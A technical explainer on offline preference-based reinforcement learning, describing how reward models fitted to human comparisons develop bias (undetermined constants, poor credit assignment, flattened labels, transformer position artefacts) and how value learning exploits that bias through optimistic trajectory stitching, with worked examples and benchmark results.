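# Reward-model ensembles and reward-label bias in offline preference-based reinforcement learning

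## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and human comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making program, such as a robot's controller, from recordings and human judgement alone. People watch pairs of short clips and say which is better. A neural network learns from their answers to score behaviour, then scores a much larger store of recordings, and a learning algorithm uses the scored recordings to derive a controller. The controller never acts in the world while it is learning. These methods are useful because a good scoring rule is hard to write by hand, and letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) gave an early statement of the idea in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They noted that the clips already exist and only need replaying, so neither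 the questions to people nor the training requires a simulator.

### States, actions and rewards

Walker2d is a standard test case in which a simulated two-legged robot can move only forwards and backwards. At each time step, the controller receives a *state*, here the positions and speeds of the robot's torso and joints, and responds with an *action*, here six motor torques. The simulator then advances by a fraction of a second and produces the next state. A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions. A *trajectory* is a recording of successive states and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory.

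A *reward* is a number attached to each step. Walker2d has a hand-written reward that increases with forward speed, adds a bonus for staying upright and subtracts a small penalty for effort. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Most algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Usually the policy tries actions and learns from the results, whereas offline reinforcement learning learns only from a fixed dataset.

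### From comparisons to rewards

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning infers rewards from human comparisons when no reward function has been written. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as two phases. The first fits a reward model to a small dataset of trajectory segment pairs that people have compared, then uses the model to label a large unlabelled dataset of trajectories with rewards. The second trains a policy on the labelled data with an offline algorithm.

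In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) told paid annotators to judge Walker2d robots by gait first and distance second. Annotators were to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that was about to fall, slipped or walked on one leg, even if the normal walker had covered less distance. If both robots walked steadily, annotators were to prefer the one that had travelled further. They could mark a pair as equal if they could not decide.

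Each judgement concerns a whole segment, but the offline algorithm needs a number for every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. Let $\hat r(s,a)$ be the reward model's output for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of those outputs over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is then

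$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^0) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^1)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\hat R(\sigma^0) - \hat R(\sigma^1)\right)}.$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half. Write $y = 1$ if the person preferred $\sigma^1$, $y = 0$ if the person preferred $\sigma^0$, and $y = 0.5$ for a tie. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the preference dataset:

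$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\right].$$

Suppose each segment has three steps. The network currently gives $\sigma^1$ rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 1.8, and $\sigma^0$ rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ is 0.73. If the person prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person prefers $\sigma^0$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training lowers the rewards in $\sigma^1$ and raises those in $\sigma^0$. The loss has the same slope with respect to each of the three rewards in a segment, because only their sum enters the formula. One answer therefore gives no information about which step led to the preference. This is one source of *reward bias*, the systematic error in the learned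 rewards relative to the true ones.

Once the reward model fits the comparisons reasonably well, it assigns a predicted reward to every step in the unlabelled dataset. In the locomotion tasks of Yuan and colleagues, a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons labels as many as two million recorded steps. Their standard reward model is a small network with three layers of 256 units, and they train three copies as an ensemble to make reward learning more stable. Since reward learning and policy learning are separate, any offline algorithm can then learn a policy from the labelled data, treating the labels exactly as it would treat true rewards.

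### Why untried actions look too good

Most offline algorithms rely on value learning. They train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. The network does not have to wait for the end of a trajectory to learn this, because the estimate for one step can borrow from the estimate for the next. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

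$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This borrowing goes by the name of bootstrapping, and the gap between estimate and target is the temporal-difference error.

The maximum causes errors because it ranges over every action the robot could take in $s'$, including many that no recording contains. $Q$ is a guess for those actions, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. Suppose the best recorded action in $s'$ is worth 10, and the network assigns a value of 14 to an untried action that is really worth 6. The target for the previous step rises by about 4, and this error then raises the targets for earlier steps. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes how such errors compound during training until the policy is very poor or learning collapses.

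*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot learning by trial and error can correct an overrated action by trying it and getting a disappointing result, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. The paper adds that training evaluates $Q$ only at recorded states, so unfamiliar actions, rather than unfamiliar states, corrupt the estimates, although the finished policy may still reach unfamiliar states when it runs.

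The general remedy is *pessimism*, which means assigning values below the best estimate where the data give little support. Pessimism cannot replace missing data, so how much can be learned still depends on the dataset's *coverage*, meaning how well it includes the states and actions a good policy would visit. Steier (2025) surveys the theory in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and notes that when the standard measure of poor coverage is infinite, no method can be relied on to improve the policy without further assumptions. The three algorithms used most in this field's experiments apply pessimism about actions in quite different ways.

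**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** changes the value estimates. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the usual temporal-difference loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high estimated values, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the estimated values of these actions and raises those of recorded ones, so an untried action keeps a high value only if the rest of the loss outweighs the penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that when $\mu$ matches the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so individual actions that are common in the data can still be overestimated. It accounts for sampling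 noise in the rewards but not for systematic errors.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces **implicit Q-learning (IQL)**, which avoids estimating the value of untried actions. It trains a second network $V(s)$ to estimate the value of a good recorded action in state $s$, and uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. To make $V$ reflect good actions rather than average ones, it fits an *expectile*, a kind of mean in which underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the ordinary mean is 5, while the expectile with parameter $\tau = 0.9$ is 9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then learns by imitating recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with $Q - V$.

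**TD3+BC** constrains the policy. TD3 is an existing algorithm for learning by trial and error, and BC stands for behaviour cloning, or plain imitation of recorded actions. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made TD3 work offline with one main change, an imitation term in the policy update. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\alpha\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2,$$

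so that it seeks high value but pays for every departure from the recorded action $a$. *SelfBC* (2024) sets out the losses in full. TD3+BC trains two value networks and takes the lower of their estimates for its targets, which is a further guard against overestimation. It also rescales $Q$, so that one setting of $\alpha$ can serve for datasets with very different rewards.

### Trajectory stitching

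Value learning can produce a policy better than anything in the recordings. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *D4RL* with one recording that runs from A to B and another that runs from B to C. A learner can join the two to travel from A to C, although no recording does. They call this *stitching*. Bootstrapping is enough for stitching because B has the same value in both recordings. Once the learner finds from the second recording that B leads somewhere good, it also assigns a higher value to the first recording's steps towards B.

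A policy learned from preferences can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) recorded a simulated robot moving between random points on a small grid. A person then indicated a preference for segments in which the robot moved anticlockwise. The learned policy circled the area anticlockwise without stopping, although no recording contained a complete circle.

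Pure imitation would have had no example to copy there. So stitching is normally an advantage if the rewards are correct, particularly where recorded segments are joined. It helps most when the recordings are mediocre or were made for another purpose.

### The Decision Transformer

Another approach treats control as sequence prediction instead of estimating values, much as a language model predicts the next word. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. Tu and colleagues describe its training data as trajectories in which each step contains the state, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent history and the return-to-go. In effect, it learns what the recorded controllers did when a given return followed.

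To use the trained network, an operator gives it a target return, usually a high one, and it predicts an action to match. After each step, the operator's program subtracts the reward received from the target, and the network predicts the next action. When the rewards come from a reward model, the returns-to-go in the training data are sums of its labels.

Such a return-conditioned policy is less able to stitch together parts of different recordings, because each return it trains on comes from a single recording. Suppose one recording goes from A through B to a dead end and earns nothing; another goes from E through B to C and earns 10; and a third goes from A to F and earns 3. Value learning gives B a value near 10, so the resulting policy goes from A to B. The Decision Transformer, when asked for a high return, tends to go from A to F, because 3 is the highest return recorded from A.

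Kostrikov and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with IQL on standard benchmarks with true rewards. Across nine locomotion datasets, the Decision Transformer scored 672.6 points in total and IQL scored 692.4. Across six datasets in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze, the Decision Transformer scored 112.2 in total and IQL scored 378.0. The Decision Transformer scored zero on all four medium and large mazes. The locomotion data include many near-optimal trajectories that a learner can follow, while the larger mazes have few or none. Weak stitching therefore hurts performance when the rewards are true, though Tu and colleagues argue that it can protect the learner when they are wrong.

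### The test beds

Most experiments use D4RL, the collection of datasets that Fu and colleagues released for offline reinforcement learning. A dataset typically holds about a million steps, and a simulator is available for testing the finished policy. The locomotion tasks involve three simulated bodies: Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Three kinds of data are in common use for each:

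- *medium*: a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early;
- *medium-replay*: everything that policy experienced on the way to the medium level, which makes for a smaller and more varied set;
- *medium-expert*: equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour.

Adroit is a harder domain, in which a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Its *human* datasets contain only 25 demonstrations per task. Its *cloned* datasets are half demonstrations and half output from a policy trained to imitate them. In AntMaze, the maze domain in the comparison above, the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The recordings mostly lead elsewhere, so success on the larger mazes depends on stitching. Meta-World is a separate suite of table-top tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing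 a button. Researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds.

D4RL includes true rewards, which experimenters hide when they study preferences. Many studies use a simulated judge, a script that prefers whichever segment has the higher true reward. Yuan and colleagues instead paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare segments, and gathered 2,000 comparisons per task. Segments last 200 steps (about four seconds of video) in locomotion and AntMaze, and 50 steps in Adroit. They gave each annotator written criteria and five worked examples, checked answers to a small set of questions against those of experts, and discarded labels that fell short. In a trial on a driving task, these measures together raised agreement with experts to 98%.

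Results usually appear as a *normalised score*:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy} - \text{return of a random policy}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the two reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135, so a score of 43.3 means a return of roughly 5,100. In locomotion the expert is a policy trained by trial and error, and in Adroit it is an imitation policy refined by further training, so a good policy can exceed 100. In AntMaze 100 is the highest possible score, and the figure is the percentage of successful runs. The score uses the hidden true reward even for a policy that learned from human labels, so a policy would get no credit for pleasing the annotators in ways the hand-written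 reward does not measure.

Yuan and colleagues ran all three value-learning algorithms with true rewards and with rewards learned from each kind of judge. These are their average scores over the nine locomotion datasets, with the standard reward model:

| Algorithm | True rewards | Learned from a simulated judge | Learned from crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
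| TD3+BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |

Learned rewards lower IQL's score by about 8 points and CQL's by about 28. CQL's drop is nearly as large with the simulated judge, whose answers always agree with the true reward, so careless annotators cannot be the main cause. Much of the drop comes from collapses like the one on Hopper's medium-replay data, where CQL scores 95.1 with true rewards, 2.1 with the simulated judge and 1.8 with crowd labels. TD3+BC does badly only with crowd labels, and recovers to 71.8 when a transformer replaces the standard reward model. Each score averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little, but gaps of 20 points or more suggest that how much learned rewards hurt performance depends heavily on the algorithm.

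## What reward bias is and where it comes from

Learned labels can be wrong even when every answer behind them is right. For a recorded step with state $s$ and action $a$, the reward bias is the signed error of the label:

$$b(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the true reward and both rewards are on the same scale. If a step is really worth 2 and the model labels it 3, the bias is +1. In statistics, bias usually means the average error over many repetitions of a study. Here it means the error of the one model in use, whatever the cause. Once that model has labelled the dataset, the policy learner meets the same wrong number every time it returns to the step.

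Tu and colleagues use "reward bias" mainly for reward labels that are too high. Labels can also be too low, and the two errors often occur together.

Reward bias differs from three other kinds of error. The first is random noise in the answers, such as an annotator pressing the wrong key. This noise is an error about a pair of segments, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for it by treating preferences as probabilities. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but when there are few comparisons, some of their effect remains and becomes part of the bias.

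Another source of apparent bias is a benchmark reward that does not match what people want. Tu and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah's hand-written reward may favour ways of moving that people would not choose. A model could then reproduce the annotators' preferences perfectly and still appear biased when compared with the benchmark reward. This is one possible reason they give for their method's modest HalfCheetah scores. The other is that transformers are weak at stitching, and they did not separate the two effects. The problem does not arise with a simulated judge, because its answers come from the benchmark reward.

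The third is the overestimated action value described in the previous section. That error concerns unrecorded actions and arises even when every reward is correct. Reward bias also affects recorded steps, which offline algorithms treat as reliable.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some errors in a learned reward would remain even with unlimited honest preference labels. The simplest is a constant added to the reward at every step. If the two steps of segment A are worth 1 and 2, and those of segment B are worth 0 and 1, the sums are 3 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring A is 0.88. Adding 5 to every step changes the sums to 13 and 11, but the difference is still 2, so the probability stays the same. In general, a constant $c$ adds $kc$ to the sum of any $k$-step segment, so comparisons between segments of equal length contain no information about $c$. The crowd-labelled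 datasets consist entirely of such comparisons.

The network's design and initialization determine the constant instead. If the last layer adds a trainable number to its output, that number enters both sums equally, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it at its initial value. The reward model of Tu and colleagues passes its output through a tanh function, which limits the constant by keeping every reward between −1 and 1 but doesn't determine it.

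Adding a constant to every reward does no harm if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyses this case. Its proof for preferences measures the reward model's error by how much the error in total reward varies between recordings, which a constant doesn't change.

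The constant matters when episodes can end early. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. Hopper's medium dataset has a million steps in 2,186 recordings, an average of about 457 steps each, although an episode can last 1,000. HalfCheetah's medium dataset has 999 recordings, so nearly all of them must run to the limit.

Suppose a robot can lunge, which earns 1.5 but makes it fall and ends the episode, or walk steadily for two steps, which earns 1 per step. Walking steadily is better because it earns 2 in total. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the lunge earns 0.5 and walking steadily earns 0, so the best policy is to fall over. Yet the original and shifted reward functions fit every equal-length comparison equally well. Adding a positive constant has the opposite effect, because it rewards the robot for staying upright whatever else it does.

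Over longer episodes the effect can be large. With discount factor $\gamma$, a constant $c$ changes the return of a $T$-step episode by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, shifting the reward by $c$ at every step changes the discounted return by about $63c$ when the robot falls after 100 steps and almost $100c$ when it lasts for 1,000. A shift of −0.5 therefore lowers the return by about 18 more for the robot that stays upright than for the one that falls.

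A reward model can also shift reward between steps that always occur together. Suppose the robot crouches and then jumps in every recording. The true reward is 0 for the crouch and 2 for the jump, but a model could assign 5 to the crouch and −3 to the jump. The total is still 2, so the model makes the same predictions as the true reward for any comparison in which the two steps appear together. The biases of +5 and −5 cancel for a policy that crouches and jumps. But a policy that learns to crouch, straighten up and crouch again collects 5 for each crouch, even though the true reward for crouching is 0.

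A segment that stops between the crouch and the jump gives some information about how to divide the reward between them. Such segments are rare, because a 200-step segment keeps 199 pairs of neighbouring steps together and separates only the two pairs at its ends.

Comparisons also determine the overall scale of the rewards poorly. The only evidence of scale is the judge's inconsistency, since a judge who often picks the worse segment must see small differences. If the judge is perfectly consistent and the model already ranks every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss, so the scale depends on when training stops. Tu and colleagues stop after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if the model predicts more than 96.8% of the training comparisons correctly. The definition of bias requires a common scale because multiplying every reward by the same positive number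 does not change which policy is best.

### Few answers, each about many steps

Tu and colleagues trace reward bias to limited feedback, the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps, and the approximation errors of neural networks. Limited feedback is the easiest to quantify. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so 2,000 comparisons provide at most 2,000 bits, or about 3,200 if annotators may declare a tie. The usual reward model has more than 70,000 weights. Many settings of these weights fit the answers about equally well, but the rewards they predict can differ widely on steps unlike those in the compared segments.

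*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) warns that reward models fitted to few preferences tend to overfit and generalise poorly. Such a model may reward an incidental feature that appeared more often in the preferred segments.

The variety of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Yang and colleagues analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. For each compared pair, they sum the features over each segment and take the difference. If a feature, or some combination of features, hardly ever differs between compared segments, the answers hardly constrain its weight. Their error bound loosens as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from these differences shrinks. The undetermined constant corresponds to a feature with the same value at every step. Such a feature never differs between equal-length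 segments, so its eigenvalue is zero.

Credit assignment is difficult because each preference answer depends on a segment's total reward. Suppose a two-step segment has true rewards of 9 and 1, and the model has learned that the total is 10. If the model can't tell the steps apart, the natural guess is 5 for each, which gives biases of −4 and +4. Only segments that contain one kind of step without the other can correct this. Until the model has enough of them, it gives too much reward to poor steps in good segments and too little to good steps in poor segments. For example, if a robot stumbles and recovers during an otherwise fast run, the model is likely to overrate the stumble.

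### What the missing step rewards cost

Ren and Xie calculated how much more data a learner needs when it is given only total rewards. In their setting, every episode lasts $H$ steps and each true step reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner has $n$ recorded episodes, each with a single label that may be noisy but on average equals the episode's total reward.

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. For each step, state and action, we divide how often the best policy takes that action there by how often the recordings do, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If $C = 2$, everything the best policy does appears in the recordings at least half as often as the policy does it.

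Ren and Xie prove that a pessimistic algorithm can find a policy whose expected return falls short of the best by at most about

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. To bring the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ recordings. They also prove a matching lower bound. There are problems with $C$ no greater than 2 on which every algorithm falls short by at least a constant times $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. No cleverer method can avoid needing about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recordings in the worst case.

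Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learners that see the reward at every step. Having only one label per recording adds a factor of $H$ to the number of recordings, which corresponds to a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the shortfall. If $\varepsilon$ is a fixed fraction of the maximum return $H$, doubling the episode length quadruples the number of recordings needed with one label each, but only doubles it under the step-level formula.

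Their hard example is a chain of $H$ steps, with one state and two actions at each step. One action earns $\Delta$ more than the other, and the learner must discover which. The recorded actions are random. The label is either 0 or $H$, and the probability that it is $H$ equals the total reward divided by $H$. The number of recordings then follows in three steps:

1. Changing the action at one step changes the total reward by $\Delta$, and so changes the probability of the high label by only $\Delta/H$.
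2. Detecting such a small change in a roughly even chance takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ recordings.
3. A policy that errs at a fixed share of the steps loses about $H\Delta$. Setting this loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\Delta = \varepsilon/H$, and hence $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recordings.

The transitions are certain and the recordings cover both actions well, so the whole difficulty comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one noisy label.

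The extra factor of $H$ comes from comparing the worst case for each kind of learner, and the two worst cases are different problems. On this chain, step-level rewards would reduce the requirement by more than a factor of $H$, to about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. The requirement also depends heavily on the noise in the labels. If each label were the exact total, the learner could treat the recordings as linear equations and solve the chain with not many more than $H$ of them.

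The formulas also do not show whether 2,000 labels are enough for a particular robot. For $H = 200$ and a shortfall of 20, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is 4 million, but with the constant that Ren and Xie prove, the lower bound is about 4. The result is much more useful for understanding how the required number of labels grows with episode length than for estimating that number.

Ren and Xie then replace the numerical labels with comparisons between whole recordings. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with sensitivity $\beta$, so the probability of preferring one recording is a logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference in total reward. The leading term $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$ survives, multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$, where

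$$\alpha = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\min_{|w|\le H}\frac{e^{\beta w}}{(1+e^{\beta w})^2}.$$

Ren and Xie treat the multiplier $1/\alpha$ as a constant of the preference model, but it depends on the episode length $H$. With $\beta = 1$ and 10 steps, $1/\alpha$ is about 44,000, so the guarantee requires that many times more comparisons. For longer episodes, $1/\alpha$ grows roughly as $e^{\beta H}$.

The reason is that lopsided comparisons reveal little about the size of the gap. A judge with $\beta = 1$ picks the better recording 99.988% of the time when the totals differ by 9 and 99.995% of the time when they differ by 10, so telling the two cases apart takes a great many answers. The multiplier allows for the most lopsided comparison possible, so it may greatly overstate the difficulty when most compared recordings are of similar quality. The matching lower bound applies to numerical labels, so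 it does not show how much of the multiplier is necessary.

Much worse results are possible when the goal is something other than a sum. In an all-or-nothing task, an episode succeeds only if every step is right. Ren and Xie use a similar chain, in which one of the two actions at each step is correct and the label is 1 if all $H$ actions are correct and 0 otherwise. A random recording succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so almost every label is 0. They prove that any learner's expected shortfall is at least

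$$\tfrac14\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

on some version of the chain, where a perfect policy scores 1. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ recordings, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 280 trillion for 50.

Each correct action appears in half the recordings and $C$ is still 2, but this coverage of individual steps does not help because the data lack the complete correct sequence. In the all-or-nothing task, a recording with 19 correct actions out of 20 receives 0, as does one with 18. When the goal is a sum, the first has a slightly higher average label, and the learner can learn from the difference.

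Ren and Xie connect this objective with language models' solutions to mathematical problems, where a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. The locomotion benchmarks sum rewards, so the exponential bound does not apply to them. The bound would be relevant if people judged a long recording only by whether anything had gone wrong.

### Labels that bunch in the middle

These guarantees assume that the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes the true reward function. A neural network trained on a few thousand comparisons may learn a reward function that is far from the true one.

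Yang and colleagues compared fitted and true rewards on two tasks, running and flipping, for a simulated two-legged walker. Their dataset contained 5,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each, generated by a program that explored without a task. In their main setting, a script compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments by true total reward and labeled a pair as a tie when the totals differed by less than 5% of the average segment's total.

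The Bradley–Terry rewards collapsed towards the middle of the range. This implies bias in both directions, with labels too high for steps with a low true reward and too low for steps with a high one. The policies that Yang and colleagues obtained from the fitted rewards also earned much lower returns than policies obtained from the true rewards. The judge's answers came from the true reward, so human error cannot explain the collapse.

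Yang and colleagues describe the result as reward over-optimisation, but the mismatch is in the labels before any policy is trained on them. Compressing the rewards evenly would be harmless, because it only rescales them and adds a constant, which doesn't change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length. The lower returns therefore suggest that the model also ranked many steps wrongly.

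Tu and colleagues found similarly flat labels when the preferences came from humans. They plotted the first 100 steps of the worst recording in HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset. The raw labels hardly changed from one state to the next, while the true rewards varied much more. This evidence covers only part of one recording, but it comes from a different simulated body and a different kind of judge.

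Segment length is a likely explanation. Over 200 steps, an average difference of 0.025 per step adds up to 5, which is enough for the Bradley–Terry model to predict the preferred segment with 99.3% confidence. The reward model of Tu and colleagues outputs values from −1 to 1, so it can fit the comparison almost perfectly using little more than 1% of its range. After that, the loss does very little to spread the labels further. Dividing credit equally adds to the effect, as when rewards of 9 and 1 both become 5.

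When labels are flat, a small error can reverse the order of two steps. If their labels should differ by 0.025, an error of 0.05 on one of them can do this, and an error on one step out of 200 will barely affect the comparisons.

### Recordings longer than the training segments

A more elaborate network can introduce its own errors. The standard reward model scores each state and action separately. The Preference Transformer also uses earlier steps, and an attention layer estimates how much each step contributed to the judge's preference. This is meant to improve credit assignment, since people may base a judgement on a few decisive moments.

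Tu and colleagues used both models to label a Hopper episode of 712 steps, from the first jump to the final fall. The simple network's reward changed as the robot jumped, landed and fell. The transformer's reward responded much less to these events, and over the first 600 steps it rose and fell in a pattern that repeated every 200 steps.

The period matches the length of the training segments. A transformer receives a code for each step's position in the sequence, and this one was trained only on positions up to 200. Tu and colleagues suggest that it would therefore process a whole episode poorly if given it all at once. Cutting the episode into 200-step pieces avoids positions beyond 200, but the position codes restart with each piece, and the reward pattern repeats with them. The 712 steps divide into three full pieces and a remainder of 112, which fits a pattern that lasts for 600 steps.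 Tu and colleagues consider this a probable cause but did not test it, for example by changing the length of the pieces.

If they are right, the label depends partly on where the cuts fall. The robot's same posture and movement could receive different rewards at the 10th and the 190th step of a piece. More comparisons of 200-step segments would not remove the problem, because none of them would contain a longer sequence.

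On the medium-replay datasets, Tu and colleagues also found that policies performed worse, and their scores fluctuated more during training, when they were trained on the transformer's labels rather than the simple network's. They chose the simple network for their own method. However, TD3+BC did much better on crowd labels with a transformer, so the better reward model may depend on the algorithm that uses its reward labels.

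## How an overestimated reward misleads the policy

Value learning adds each step's reward label to the estimated value of the next state, so a label that is too high can change which action looks best many steps earlier. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with an example small enough to work out by hand.

### Six states and a bad join

The controller starts in state 1 or state 2, moves to state 3 or state 4, and finishes in state 5 or state 6. Every action has a certain outcome. The dataset contains four recordings: 1-3-5, 1-4-6, 2-4-5 and 2-4-6. These are the rewards:

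| Step | True reward | Learned label | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3→5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1→4 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2→4 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4→5 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 4→6 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The preference dataset holds four comparisons between whole recordings:

| Preferred | Rejected | True totals | Totals of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-5 | 1-4-6 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
| 2-4-5 | 1-4-6 | 4.5 and 2 | 5 and 3 |
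| 2-4-5 | 1-3-5 | 4.5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| 1-3-5 | 2-4-6 | 4 and 3.5 | 4 and 3.5 |

The labels put every pair in the right order. Anyone who tested the reward model on these comparisons would find it 100% accurate.

Value learning, without discounting, then chooses a path from state 1. The best step out of state 4 has a label of 3, so state 4 is valued at 3, and going there from state 1 is valued at 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Going to state 3 is valued at 2 + 2 = 4. The policy therefore takes 1-4-5, whose true return is 3, instead of 1-3-5, whose true return is 4.

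No recording contains the path 1-4-5. Value learning stitched it from the first half of 1-4-6 and the second half of 2-4-5, and Tu and colleagues call the mistake optimistic trajectory stitching. (A return-conditioned policy would take 1-3-5, which has the higher total of the two recordings that start in state 1.)

The stitched path is also more overrated than any recording. Its total is 1.5 too high, while the total for the most overrated recording, 1-4-6, is 1 too high. In 2-4-5, the underrated step 2→4 offsets half of the error on 4→5. The stitched path replaces 2→4 with 1→4, which is overrated as well.

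### Why the comparisons do not prevent it

Tu and colleagues assumed the label of 3 for their example. The preference loss partly indicates whether fitting would produce such a label. Summed over the four comparisons, the loss is 1.15 for the true rewards and 1.23 for the labels in the table, so these exact labels fit slightly worse than the true rewards.

But if we start from the true rewards and raise only the label of 4→5, every increase lowers the loss, because that step occurs in two of the comparisons, both times in the preferred recording. When the label reaches 3, the loss is 0.83 and the two paths from state 1 tie at 4. At 3.5, the loss is 0.75 and value learning takes the wrong path.

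One more comparison, between the single steps 2→4 and 4→5, could expose the error. The judge would prefer 2→4, because the true rewards are 2.5 and 2, but the labels of 2 and 3 favor 4→5. Exact totals for the recordings would also be enough, because the total for 1-4-5 equals the total for 1-4-6 plus that for 2-4-5 minus that for 2-4-6, which is 2 + 4.5 − 3.5 = 3. The four answers give only the order of the recordings, and the best path from state 1 depends on the sizes of the gaps between their totals.

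### Why the maximum selects overestimates

Estimation errors can mislead the policy even when they average zero, because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate selects partly for quality and partly for error. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 on average. With 100 actions, it is too high by 2.51 on average.

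Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let the learned score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. The expected true reward of an option with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

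If the true rewards and the errors vary equally, only half of an option's apparent advantage is real. Flat labels are especially prone to this inflation because the part that follows the true reward varies little, so error makes up more of any difference between them.

Stitching gives the learner far more paths to choose from. Suppose ten recordings all pass through the same five states in the same order. Those states divide each recording into six stretches, and the learner can take each stretch from any of the ten, which gives a million possible paths. The path with the highest estimated reward can be much more overrated than any of the ten recordings, though it is less overrated than the highest of a million independent estimates would be, because many paths share stretches and therefore share errors.

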